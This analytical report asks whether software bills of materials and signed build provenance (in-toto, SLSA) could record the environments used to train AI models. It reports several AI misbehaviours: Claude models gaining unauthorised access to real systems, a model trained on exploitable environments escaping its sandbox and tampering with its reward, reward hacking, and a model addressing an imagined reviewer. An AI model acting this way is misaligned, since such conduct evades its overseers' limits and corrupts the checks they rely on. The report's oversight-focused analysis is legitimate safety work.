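# Software bills of materials and signed provenance as models for recording AI training environments

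## What a record of training environments would have to show

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Software makers use SBOMs alongside signed records of how they built a program, and two frameworks, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), standardize those records. A customer can use the SBOM to check whether a product contains a library with a known flaw, and the signed records to check whether a downloaded file came from the source code that its maker published.

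AI developers have a similar record-keeping problem. They train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reinforcement-learning environment consists of the tasks, the tools, the surroundings in which the model acts, and the scoring code. If each training run came with a signed record of the exact environments used, someone outside the company could check what the developer had trained the model to do. It is not yet clear whether the tools used for ordinary software can supply such a record, and the answer depends a good deal on who one thinks might be lying.

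Any inventory of training environments would have to be one that machines can write and read, because a single developer could buy millions of tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, heard that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000. They also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. At those prices, $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy between half a million and five million of them.

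### One coding task, part by part

Take an invented example. A Python calendar library gives February 2100 twenty-nine days, although 2100 is not a leap year, and a developer turns the bug into a training task. Harbor, an open-source framework with a public format for such tasks, stores each one as a directory of files. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* lists the usual contents, which for the calendar bug would look roughly like this:

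| Part | File | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | `instruction.md` | "February 2100 has the wrong number of days. Fix it." |
| Container image | `environment/Dockerfile` | Recipe for a small, sealed Linux system holding the library at one point in its history |
| Scoring program | `tests/test.sh` | Runs the library's tests and writes 1 or 0 to a reward file |
| Settings | `task.toml` | Time limit, memory, processor share |
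| Reference solution (optional) | `solution/solve.sh` | The real fix, to confirm that the task is solvable |

During training, the model reads the task text, searches the code, edits a file, perhaps runs some tests, and stops. The scoring program then scores the attempt. The model attempts the same task many times because it learns from the contrast between successful and failed attempts.

The table has no row for tools. Hugging Face's *Environments*, a catalogue of ready-made environments, includes a coding environment with its own shell, file editing and search. In Harbor, the user picks an agent program when starting the run, and the model's shell or editor can come from that program. A record of such a Harbor task would need a separate entry for the agent program.

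A record can also miss the scoring program. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for generating coding tasks from existing source code, keeps this program outside the model's container while the model works and adds it only at grading, when it returns a pass or a fail. A record of the container image alone would therefore omit the program that determines the reward. Sometimes a second language model does the grading from a written rubric, and then the record has to identify that model as well.

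Small differences in these files can change what a model learns from the task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model may cheat on a repository task by looking up future commits, or later saved versions of the code. If the calendar image still contains the library's full history, including the correct fix, a model that copies the fix earns the same score as one that works out the leap-year rule. An otherwise identical image without the hidden history folder would not reward copying, but the description "calendar bug, Python" fits both images.

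### The environment and the training host

Software engineers use "environment" differently, to mean the machines, containers and libraries on which a program runs. For AI training, these are the accelerator chips, operating system and numerical libraries, together called the training host in this report. A file listing the host's operating system and library versions may help someone repeat a run, but a verifier (the party doing the checking) cannot learn from it what the developer rewarded.

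The sources use "environment" in different senses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) applies the word both to reinforcement-learning tasks and to the isolated systems in which the company's workloads run. Harbor uses it only for the container and counts the task text and test script separately. Barber and Denain found that some people in the trade mean one container with one task and others mean a whole collection, so a count of "environments" is ambiguous unless the unit is defined.

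The boundary between environment and host is also not always clear in practice. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced the fault to misconfigurations in the software stack that serves its environments. That software looks like part of the host, but its configuration changed what the model learned from, so a useful record should include it along with the scoring code.

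### Why anyone would want the list

Developers need such a record themselves. In a post on 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments on pre-release models for several weeks, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. It used the time to build a classifier that monitors the model's behaviour inside those environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for a newer version of the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) relayed the announcement, so the account of what stopped and for how long is still Anthropic's own.

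Anthropic had intervened more extensively in April 2026, when it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could vet them. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults such as broken tasks and openings for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended). Each repaired environment had to be certified again before it could enter another run. To do this, a company has to know which environments it owns, which runs use them, and how to tell a repaired version from the broken one. The post does not describe how Anthropic keeps track of this.

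An outside party might instead want the list to help determine whether a model is an AI tool or an autonomous general agent. Some proposals for governing AI would permit tools, which do a bounded job at a person's direction, and forbid autonomous general agents, which pursue goals across many kinds of work on their own. The finished model is poor evidence of which it is. Google, writing about tampering with published models, argued that inspecting a model is not enough to reveal whether someone has planted bad behaviour in it, and that one has to know how its maker created it. The training environments are part of that history. Scoring a model only on predicting protein shapes rewards very different behaviour from scoring it on day-long assignments across a browser, a mailbox and a payment account.

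An Anthropic experiment gives fairly direct evidence that a list of a model's training environments carries information about how the model will behave. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that its reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed computing space meant to contain it), attacked simulated outside infrastructure and tampered with its own reward. The same model did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. This was the company's own study, with simulated tools and an unusually bad selection of tasks, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training explains all misalignment. Anthropic also linked later incidents, some involving US government websites, to shortcomings in training environments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic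 cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

It is difficult to judge from the record whether a developer is training a tool or an agent. The calendar task could be used to train either a modest coding assistant or a general agent, so the judgement has to rest on the whole mix of environments, and a few missing entries could reverse it. Models also generalise. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed its Mythos Preview model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had carried over from environments whose prompts did. A list of environments is evidence of what the developer rewarded, but what the model learned may be broader. Barber and Denain report that developers also collect successful attempts from environments and train models to imitate them, which a record confined to reinforcement learning would miss.

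### Digest, signature, attestation, provenance

A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the calendar task's test script would produce an unrelated digest. Some training environments already have digests. Harbor's *Publishing a dataset* shows a manifest that lists each task by name and by the SHA-256 digest of its archive, and Harbor (2026) gives every published task a digest and a revision number, plus optional tags. Meridian Labs, whose software runs Harbor tasks, lets users request a set of coding tasks by a digest beginning `01e28d85`. The default request is for "latest", a label that moves to new contents whenever the publisher issues a new version.

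A digest protects against deceit only if it is hard to produce two different files that share it. Finding a second file to match a given SHA-256 digest should take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. A developer planning to show one environment and train on another could write both files and would only need them to match each other, which should take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts and is still infeasible. The practical weakness is that the digest of a task archive covers the recipe for the container, not the container itself, and a recipe that fetches the newest version of some package can build different containers on different days.

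A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a private key, who uses that key to compute the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the firm that sold the calendar task signs the task's digest, the buyer can confirm that the archive is the one the firm released, but not that the task is good.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named party about an artifact that the statement identifies by its digest. For example, an environment review team could sign the statement "The task with this digest passed our review for reward hacking on 12 May." *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, builds its whole scheme from such claims, each tied to the identity of whoever makes it. The reader decides whether to trust that identity before looking at the claim.

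Provenance is an attestation by identity A that process P produced model X from inputs I. For a training run it might read, "This training program, starting from the checkpoint with digest C1 and using the environments with digests E1 to E900, produced the checkpoint with digest C2." A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Google proposed treating a training process as a "build" and the training data as a "dependency", the software terms for compiling a program and for the outside code it relies on. An environment would then also be a dependency, but unlike a library, which contributes fixed code to a build, it runs during training, and the data it yields depend on what the model does inside it.

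### Four questions to put to any such record

The value of a training environment record depends on whether it is bound to the specific training run, whether it is complete and accurate, and who would notice if its description were false.

Binding fails when a genuine record describes a different run or different versions of the inputs. After the notes to "the reviewer" and other signs of reward hacking appeared, Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. "The environments used for Mythos Preview" could then mean the environments before the change, after it, or both. To be bound to a run, a record would need the digests of the starting and final checkpoints and of each environment version used between them.

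A record of training environments would have to show that it is complete, which a signature alone cannot do. Anthropic's review of its evaluation incidents illustrates the problem. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The automated search that gathered those transcripts had missed some, which came to light in August while the company was assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the scan to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The first collection was incomplete even though the company was looking for incidents in order to disclose them. If Anthropic had signed that collection, the signature would have verified, and nothing in the collection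 would have shown that transcripts were missing.

The same incidents show that an exactly recorded description can still be false. All four prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. A signed hash would have verified the exact text of those prompts, but a reader relying on them would have wrongly believed that the environment was sealed. A digest cannot show whether the text is accurate, nor can it distinguish an honest mislabelling from a deliberate one, such as labelling a task that rewards breaking into servers "customer-service practice".

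Finally, detecting a false claim depends on people as much as on files. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is that readers should trust its author less afterwards, which works only if somebody finds out. Anthropic reports that its own reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. The firms that sell environments are badly placed to help. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say to what extent customers used the products for reinforcement learning at all. METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to what detection requires, because it covers transcripts from beyond the period of the evaluation incidents and lets employees share confidential information. However, the agreement is about those incidents and is not a standing check on training.

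### Outsider, insider, producer

Whether a record holds up under these questions depends on who is attacking it. SLSA illustrates the different kinds of attacker with examples from ordinary software. At CodeCov, a code-testing service, an attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious file where customers would download it. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with legitimate access to the code added a change that sent funds to himself. The maker of SpySheriff sold it as protection against spyware but had built it to be malicious.

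Each has a counterpart in training. An outsider might steal a vendor's publishing password and swap the calendar task's test script for one that rewards code with a hidden flaw. A rogue insider at the AI company might make the same swap after the review team had approved the task. CoSAI raises a related risk, that an insider alters a model between the end of training and its publication, so it distinguishes a claim signed when training ends from the same claim signed at release. The producer, meaning the company that trains the model and files the record, can leave environments out of the record, for example by training on 900 and listing 850.

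An earlier version of the SLSA specification describes the insider threat as an authorised person introducing an unauthorised change. Signatures help against outsiders and rogue insiders because the company controls the signing key and, like the verifier, wants the record to match what it meant to do. An evasive developer, one that knowingly files false or partial records, also controls the key, but it has authorised the change itself. SLSA expressly excludes organisations that set out to make malicious software from its scope. An evasive developer can produce valid signatures and correct digests for all 850 environments on its list, so evidence of the 50 it left out has to come from people or systems it does not control.

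## Software bills of materials: what the lists contain and how accurate they are

A company that buys software faces a smaller version of the problem of the 50 missing environments. The seller gives the buyer a list of components, and the buyer wants to know that nothing else is in the product. The US government began convening experts on such lists in 2018, and researchers have since tested how well they work. Most of the errors they found were unintentional, so the results suggest how well an environment inventory would work if nobody tried to cheat.

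### The fields of an entry

*The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists seven data fields that an SBOM should contain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the current version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July with agencies from 13 other countries. It keeps the seven fields, renames some of them, and adds ten.

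The table applies both texts to an invented hotel-booking program that includes Log4j, a common Java library for writing log messages.

| Field | Example | NTIA, 2021 | CISA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier (now "producer") | Apache Software Foundation | Minimum | Minimum |
| Component name | log4j-core | Minimum | Minimum |
| Version | 2.14.1 | Minimum | Minimum |
| Identifier | `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1` | Minimum | Minimum |
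| Dependency relationship | Booking program includes log4j-core | Minimum | Minimum |
| SBOM author | The booking firm | Minimum | Minimum |
| Timestamp | 3 November 2021, 14:05 UTC | Minimum | Minimum |
| Component hash and its algorithm | 64 characters; SHA-256 | Recommended | Minimum |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 | Recommended | Minimum |
| Stage at which the author made the list | "After build" | Recommended | Minimum |
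| Author's signature | Signature of the booking firm | Encouraged | Minimum |
| SBOM version; name and version of the format and the tool | Version 1.0; CycloneDX; Syft | Not fields | Minimum |

Most of these fields exist so that a computer can look up a component. The identifier in the example is a package URL, a standard name for one library in one package collection, which a program can check against a database of known flaws. Neither agency made the fields compulsory. "Minimum" refers to what a customer should expect to find, and any legal duty to provide an SBOM comes from elsewhere.

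An environment inventory would depend on the hash, which NTIA recommended in 2021 but did not require. NTIA saw the hash as a way to confirm that a product contained a specific component, but noted practical difficulties. A library's source package and its compiled file have different hashes, and a tool that infers a component from the finished program may never have had the original file. An SBOM could therefore meet the 2021 minimum by naming log4j-core 2.14.1 without tying that name to a particular file. An equivalent entry for the calendar-bug task would read "calendar bug, version 3". If the vendor edited the test script and forgot to raise the version number, the entry would look correct and not show the change.

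CISA moved the hash into the minimum elements but defined it as the hash of an executable component. It also lets an SBOM omit files that are not code, although the author may include configuration files and others that matter for security. In the calendar task, the test script is executable but the task text is an ordinary text file. An SBOM could omit that text and still meet the 2026 minimum, even though changing "Fix it" to "Make the tests pass" might well change what the model learns. An environment inventory would do better to copy Harbor, whose digest covers the whole task archive, including the text.

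The field that records the stage at which a list was made is also useful for training environments. NTIA advised customers to ask for an SBOM made during the build, because a compiler may pull in a slightly different version of a component than the source code suggests. Similarly, a list that the training software writes as it loads each environment is likely to be more accurate than one compiled months later from purchase records.

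### Known unknowns

SBOM authors often cannot see everything in the product. If the booking firm buys a payment module from a supplier that keeps its contents secret, the firm can list the module but not the libraries inside it. NTIA called such gaps "known unknowns" and told authors to mark them, so that readers could tell a component with no further dependencies from one whose dependencies the author did not know. Unless the author stated that the list of a component's direct dependencies was complete, readers were to assume it was incomplete.

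CISA now asks SBOM authors who leave out required information to state whether it is unknown or withheld, and to give recipients a way to ask about redacted security information. Recipients may treat the SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

These markings would also work well for training environments. Suppose a developer uses 900 environments and holds the complete archives of 700. A vendor runs another 120 on its own servers and returns only tasks and scores, so the developer would mark their scoring programs "unknown". The developer regards the last 80 as trade secrets and would mark them "withheld". An outside reader could not judge those 80 but would know that they exist and could ask about them.

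An evasive developer would instead list 850 environments and declare the list complete. NTIA asked readers to tolerate occasional errors, but not "intentional obfuscation or willful ignorance". Readers cannot tell from the fields whether an omission was deliberate or accidental.

CISA treats checks of accuracy and completeness as outside the scope of its minimum elements, but it suggests that recipients use binary analysis tools, which examine a compiled program, to detect components missing from the SBOM. Because the buyer has the booking software, a scanner can find Log4j's files inside it whether or not the SBOM lists them. A model's weights do not contain the calendar task in any form that a scanner could extract, so the most obvious outside check on an SBOM is not available for an environment inventory.

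### Log4Shell: expected and measured benefits

In December 2021, security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library Log4j. An attacker could type a specially written line of text into a login form, for example, and when a vulnerable program logged that line, it would fetch and run the attacker's code. Installing a corrected version of the library removed the flaw. Finding every copy was harder, because many programmers had never chosen Log4j. It was included in other libraries they used, sometimes several layers down, or in products from outside suppliers.

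An organisation with accurate SBOMs for all its software can do this search by querying a database for log4j-core up to version 2.14.1. Without SBOMs, the security team has to scan its servers, search its source code and write to its suppliers. NTIA had written five months earlier that SBOM data helps firms assess the risk from a new flaw "more quickly and accurately".

Faster response with SBOMs remains more an expectation than a measured result. CISA wrote in 2026 that SBOMs significantly improve response time, but it gave no response times and named no incident. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, likewise lists shorter response times as a benefit of SBOMs for AI, which the agency had just helped to define. Measuring the benefit for Log4Shell would mean comparing how long organisations with and without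 SBOMs took to find their copies of Log4j. The comparison would also have to account for companies with good SBOMs probably having good security teams.

The 2021 minimum might not have been enough to find Log4j. NTIA required only the top-level components, with enough detail for a reader to trace the rest. An SBOM could meet that standard without listing Log4j if the library came inside another one. CISA now expects all components, including indirect ones, so that recipients can conclude that a flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not on the list. An outside verifier would want to reason about a model in the same way. If the inventory lists no tasks that involve a browser and a payment account, the verifier could conclude that the developer did not train on any, but only if the inventory is complete.

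A vulnerability in a component listed on an SBOM may not be exploitable in the product. Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026), in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, cite an estimate that this is true of about 95% of such vulnerabilities. Software makers can therefore publish separate statements, known as VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), on whether a particular flaw affects a particular product. An environment inventory would need a similar supplement, because listing a task shows that the developer used it but not what the model learned from it.

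### How far the generators disagree

Companies mostly produce SBOMs with generators, programs that read a project's files to identify its components. The most useful file for this is a lockfile, in which a package manager records the exact version of every library, including indirect dependencies. Without a lockfile, a generator has to use files that may give only a range of versions, such as "version 2 or later".

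*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested three popular generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on the same JavaScript and Rust projects and compared their output with a reference based on lockfiles. The tools' dependency lists differed substantially. When a project had no lockfile, the lists differed more or the SBOM was empty. Searching an empty SBOM for Log4j returns no match, just as searching the complete SBOM of an unaffected product does. None of the tools filled in the supplier field, which had been one of the minimum elements since 2021.

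*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) covers 55,444 SBOMs that six tools generated from 3,287 software repositories. Consistency between tools in detecting packages was as low as 7.84% to 12.77%. Every tool's accuracy was below 20% for suppliers and licences. The paper attributes many of these failures to missing or inconsistent information in the repositories, which a better generator could only partly make up for.

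*Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an earlier test by Imtiaz and colleagues, in which nine tools examined the same application and reported anywhere from 17 to 332 vulnerable dependencies. The tools also used different sources of vulnerability data, so that range overstates how much they differed in the components they found. *Software Dark Matter* also reports that many popular container images contain manually installed software that common generators miss. Training environments run in containers too, so if the recipe for the calendar task's container downloads a program directly instead of through a package manager, a generator may well miss it.

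Much of the disagreement between tools has mundane causes. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) describes a Ruby lockfile that adds a processor type to the version number of the database library `sqlite3`, so two tools may record the same library under different names. Generators also tend to scan a project's whole directory and may list items that developers use only for testing or release. *Mind the Gap* also points to the standards, which do not define precisely which dependencies belong in an SBOM, so each toolmaker decides for itself.

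An attacker can exploit these weaknesses. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a systematic review, describes "parser confusion" attacks on generators that rely on a project's metadata, the files that describe its contents. The attacker writes those files so that the generator misreads them and produces a false SBOM, which the software's maker could then sign without knowing it is false.

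CISA wrote in July 2026 that data quality had improved so much since 2021 that recipients could expect SBOM data to be accurate. The two 2026 comparisons of generators do not support this, at least for tools that scan public repositories. SBOMs that a company produces during its own build may be better, because the build system has information on what it installed, but CISA offers no measurements of them.

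An environment inventory could avoid much of this trouble. SBOM generators have to guess because they usually reconstruct a list from files written for another purpose. Training software has to load each environment, and if the tasks are in a format like Harbor's, it could record each archive's digest when it loads them. Developers would still have to agree on whether an entry means a single task or a whole collection. Otherwise each would decide for itself, as the SBOM toolmakers did.

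### Who reads the lists

The Linux Foundation surveyed 412 organisations about SBOMs in 2022. *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025) reports that 76% were working on adoption, though the survey also found doubts about the industry's commitment and the value of SBOMs to customers. According to *Wild SBOMs* (2025), 20% were already producing SBOMs and 40% were consuming them in production.

Later interviews suggest much less use. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) ranks security tasks by how widely software organisations have adopted them, and the 11 least adopted include producing SBOMs, provenance and attestations. The interviews indicated that organisations were not yet using these records, and that some may see them as compliance "checkboxes". *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) cites a finding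 that only 46% of open-source projects using SBOM generators publish their SBOMs, although the same research found adoption rising.

These findings conflict less if one separates producers from customers. Radanliev and colleagues report an estimate by the creator of Dependency-Track, an open-source program that checks SBOMs against lists of known flaws. Copies of the program sent 202 million requests to one vulnerability index in 30 days. Assuming an average of about 250 requests per organisation per day, that implies roughly 27,000 organisations. The estimate is rough, but it makes it unlikely that nobody uses SBOMs. Radanliev and colleagues believe that most users who check SBOMs for known flaws are software developers checking their own products, and they find the value to end customers much harder to establish.

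The same could easily happen with training environments. A developer has its own reasons to keep an inventory, as Anthropic's April freeze showed, and might use it every day. But if nobody outside the company reads it, a false entry could go uncorrected for years.

### SPDX, CycloneDX and the G7 guidance

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes the 2023 position of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, "including data". An SBOM that includes these is often called an AIBOM.

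The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have AI extensions. SPDX describes its AI profile as an inventory of an AI system's software components and dependencies, with their versions, licences and security references. SPDX 3.0 also has a profile for datasets. The CycloneDX extension, called ML-BOM (machine learning bill of materials), lets a producer list a dataset as a component of type `data`, with hashes and references to outside documents.

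Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAIBOM* that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX securely ties a dataset to the model trained on it. They are promoting a rival scheme, and they somewhat understate what the two formats can do. SPDX 3.0 has a `trainedOn` relationship that links a model to a dataset, and CycloneDX has a `formulation` section for describing how a component was made. A producer could use these features to record that it trained checkpoint C2 on the calendar task. However, it would probably have to invent its own label to show that the test script determined the reward, and other companies' software would not recognise that label.

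The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' national cybersecurity agencies, published the most detailed government guidance in May 2026. Its list of minimum elements for AI has 50 entries, all voluntary. They include hashes of the model and each dataset, as well as each dataset's origin, the steps used to prepare it and the software used to create or maintain it.

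Reinforcement learning appears only under "model training properties". The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group suggests that this element link to documentation naming the training techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback or Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights after scored attempts. A reader could learn from this which algorithm the developer used, but not which behaviour the training rewarded. Using a link is also a weakness because a signature on the SBOM covers the web address but not the page, so the developer could rewrite the page later and the signature would still verify.

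The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also lists "runtime environments" among its elements, but these are part of the software that runs the finished system and are unrelated to rewards. The group considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, which would have been relevant to distinguishing tools from agents, but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

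### TAIBOM

TAIBOM, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials proposed by Safronov and colleagues, comes closer to what an environment inventory needs because it represents training as a process with inputs and an output. A `TrainingData` object contains a dataset's hash, source, access time and licence. A `DataPack` groups several of these objects. A `TrainedSystem` combines a `DataPack` with `TrainingCode` and produces `Weights`, and signed hashes connect them all. For the invented run with 900 environments, the developer could create 900 `TrainingData` objects and put them in one `DataPack`. A verifier could then follow the hashes from the finished weights back to the calendar task.

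The table compares the parts of an environment record with the nearest places for them in the G7 guidance and in TAIBOM.

| Part of the record | Nearest G7 element | Nearest TAIBOM object |
|---|---|---|
| Task text and container recipe | Dataset description, identifier and hash | `TrainingData` |
| Environment version | None; the hash has to serve | Version data in `TrainingData` |
| Scoring program | Dataset dependency relationship, which covers labelling tools | `TrainingCode` |
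| Language model used for grading | None for this role | None for this role |
| Starting and final checkpoints | Model description (lineage) and model hash | `Weights` |
| Environments used in a run | Link under model training properties | `DataPack`, through `TrainedSystem` |

Even where a scoring program can be listed, nothing distinguishes it from other code. TAIBOM would list it with the numerical libraries and the scripts that start the run, and a reader would have to open the files to find out which one awarded the points. Neither scheme has a field for how many times the model attempted each environment. The calendar task and a day-long browser assignment would take up one line each, even if the developer spent 99% of the training on the browser assignment.

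Safronov and colleagues say they have not settled how finely to describe subsets of training data or model checkpoints. For a run like Mythos Preview's, a single `DataPack` would mix the environments from before and after Anthropic's mid-run change.

They also present TAIBOM as a way to detect data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a dataset. A hash can reveal changes made after the owner signed the data, but it will still match if the harmful examples were already there when the owner signed. It will also match for an environment that already rewarded cheating when the developer bought it. The comparison with SPDX and CycloneDX rests on reasoning through four use cases, so it does not show how well TAIBOM would work for a large training run.

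Radanliev and colleagues propose a different extension to SPDX and CycloneDX, with fields for the software a program loads as it runs and for how its dependencies change over time. They tested it on data-analysis workloads, where it captured these dependencies better than existing provenance systems. For AI training, it would mainly describe the training host. It could also help with container recipes that fetch the newest version of a package, because it would record which version they fetched.

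### Declared, inferred and unresolved entries

Most SBOM fields record what the SBOM's author believes but not the basis for that belief. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) describes kBs-aibom, a tool that generates CycloneDX ML-BOMs for running AI systems, including training jobs. It tries to supply the missing basis by labeling attributes as declared, inferred or unresolved and attaching a pointer to the evidence.

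For the calendar task, "the image contains no later versions of the code" would be a declared entry if it came from the vendor's description. The Python version might be inferred from a container scan. If the environment called a language model over the network to do the grading, under the name "latest", the model's exact version would be unresolved. These labels go further than known unknowns because they also help a reader decide how far to trust the filled-in fields. The vendor's claim about later versions would be an obvious entry to check.

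Koch warns that a bill of materials can show which components a tool observed, but not that the system meets a requirement or is safe. An inferred entry also depends on whoever ran the tool. An evasive developer could scan 850 of its 900 environments, keep the other 50 on machines the tool never scans, and still get accurate entries for everything it scanned. *AIBoMGen* (2026) therefore has the training platform do the recording, as a neutral third party.

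## in-toto and SLSA: signed records of how software was built

In 2020, attackers got into companies and public institutions through software updates from SolarWinds, a supplier those organisations trusted. The updates were for Orion, which monitors computer networks, and they contained hidden malicious code. The security firm FireEye detected the attack on 13 December (Pojtinger, 2022, *The SolarWinds Attack and Farm-to-table Methods in the Development Process*).

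According to SLSA, the attackers compromised the build platform, the service that turns source code into a finished program, and installed software there that added malicious behaviour during each build. SolarWinds then signed the updates as usual. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds.

A signature made directly on a file conveys only one fact, such as "we made this" or "this passed our tests", and the signer and the reader have to agree beforehand which fact it is. SolarWinds' signature did not record which source code had gone into the build or what else was running on the build machine. Signatures on training environments would leave a similar gap. If a vendor signs the calendar task and the AI company signs the finished checkpoint, both signatures can be genuine without showing that the training run used the signed task.

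### Layouts and links

Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019) designed *in-toto* to close the gaps between the steps of making and distributing software, where attackers could tamper with files. Earlier tools mostly secured one step at a time. The makers of Linux Mint, for example, had signed every package in their disk image, but attackers who compromised a web server sent users to a modified image instead.

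In in-toto, the project owner writes and signs a layout, a file that lists the expected steps, who may carry out each one, and which files may pass between steps. The person or machine that carries out a step signs a record of it called a link. The link contains the command, the digests of the inputs ("materials") and outputs ("products"), and by-products such as error messages.

In the paper's example, the project owner is Diana. One person marks a source file, `foo.c`, for release, Bob compiles it into a program, `foo`, and a third person packages the program for users. For Bob's step, the two files contain roughly the following:

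| | Diana's layout | Bob's link |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Only Bob's key may sign this step | Signature made with Bob's key |
| Command | `gcc foo.c -o foo` | `gcc foo.c -o foo` |
| Materials | `foo.c`, which must match a product of the release step | `foo.c`, with a digest beginning `bff95e` |
| Products | The step may create `foo` | `foo`, with a digest beginning `25c696` |
| Links needed | 1 | |

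The user's computer checks the package before installing it:

1. It checks Diana's signature on the layout and the layout's expiry date, which prevents an attacker from passing off an old release as current.
2. It collects the links for each step, discards any without a valid signature from a permitted key, and checks that enough remain.
3. It applies the layout's rules. The `MATCH` rule for Bob's step compares the digest of the `foo.c` that he compiled with the digest of the `foo.c` from the release step. If they differ, verification fails.
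4. It runs any inspections in the layout, such as unpacking the finished package to look for extra files, and then applies the rules again.

The same method would suit the calendar task. The vendor could sign a link when it publishes the task, the AI company's review team could sign one after checking for reward hacking, and the training software could sign one for the run. A `MATCH` rule would require the task archive in the run to have the same digest as the archive the reviewers approved. The digests would differ if an insider swapped the test script after the review, and the review team's link would be missing if someone skipped the review.

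A compromised build machine is harder to deal with. If Bob's machine adds malicious code and signs the link, the link will list the correct source file and the malicious program, and every rule will pass. To guard against this, an in-toto layout can set a threshold, which requires several parties to carry out the same step and report the same result. An attacker would then have to compromise several machines. This works only if the build process produces identical files from the same source on independent machines, and many build processes do not.

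### When someone steals a key

Torres-Arias and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with different stolen keys. The damage usually stays within one step, and the cases carry over to training environments fairly directly:

- **A key for a step that only checks something.** The attacker can fake the check. Someone with the review team's key could sign a link for a review that nobody carried out.
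- **A key for a step that produces files.** The attacker can supply a modified file, such as a calendar task whose test script rewards code with a hidden flaw. Later steps will accept it if their rules allow that file.
- **A key for a step that removes files.** The attacker can leave them in place. If the step is meant to delete the library's later history from the calendar image, the model could go on copying the fix from it.
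- **The project owner's key.** The attacker can write a new layout and replace the whole process.

The paper assumes that only the project owner has the owner's key and that no developer wants to subvert the process. But an evasive developer would be the project owner, and could sign a layout that doesn't include a review.

Verification also depends on what the signer records in each link. Torres-Arias and colleagues recommend ending each step's rules with one that rejects any file the earlier rules have not allowed. With that rule, verification would fail if the training link listed an environment that the review team had not approved, but not if the training software used the environment and left it out of the link.

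### Thirty past attacks

To evaluate in-toto, Torres-Arias and colleagues studied 30 software supply-chain breaches and incidents that occurred between January 2010 and January 2019. They worked out what access each attacker had, or probably had, and judged whether three existing in-toto deployments would have stopped each attack.

| Deployment | Attacks stopped | Use of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
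| Datadog, a company that makes monitoring software | 30 of 30 (100%) | For packaging; Datadog did not build binaries on its own infrastructure |
| Reproducible Builds, used in Debian Linux | 27 of 30 (90%) | For building |
| A "cloud native" deployment | 25 of 30 (83%) | None |

In 23 of the incidents the attackers had not compromised a signing key, and the paper concludes that all three deployments would have stopped them. The deployments differed only on the other seven. Of these, the most similar to SolarWinds is the attack on CCleaner, a computer-cleaning program. Attackers entered its build system and inserted a hidden entry point into a version that users downloaded over two million times. The first two deployments would have stopped this attack, but the third would not have, because it trusted a single builder.

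In-toto's own designers produced these percentages in a desk analysis, without replaying the attacks against a working system. Public reports did not always establish what the attackers had done. For NotPetya, which spread through Ukrainian accounting software, the designers had to assume that the attackers compromised a key. The 100% figure also depends on Datadog having combined in-toto with a secure update system. The results support the narrower claim that thresholds matter when an attacker controls a key. They are not evidence about producers who deceive their customers, because the threat model excludes rogue developers.

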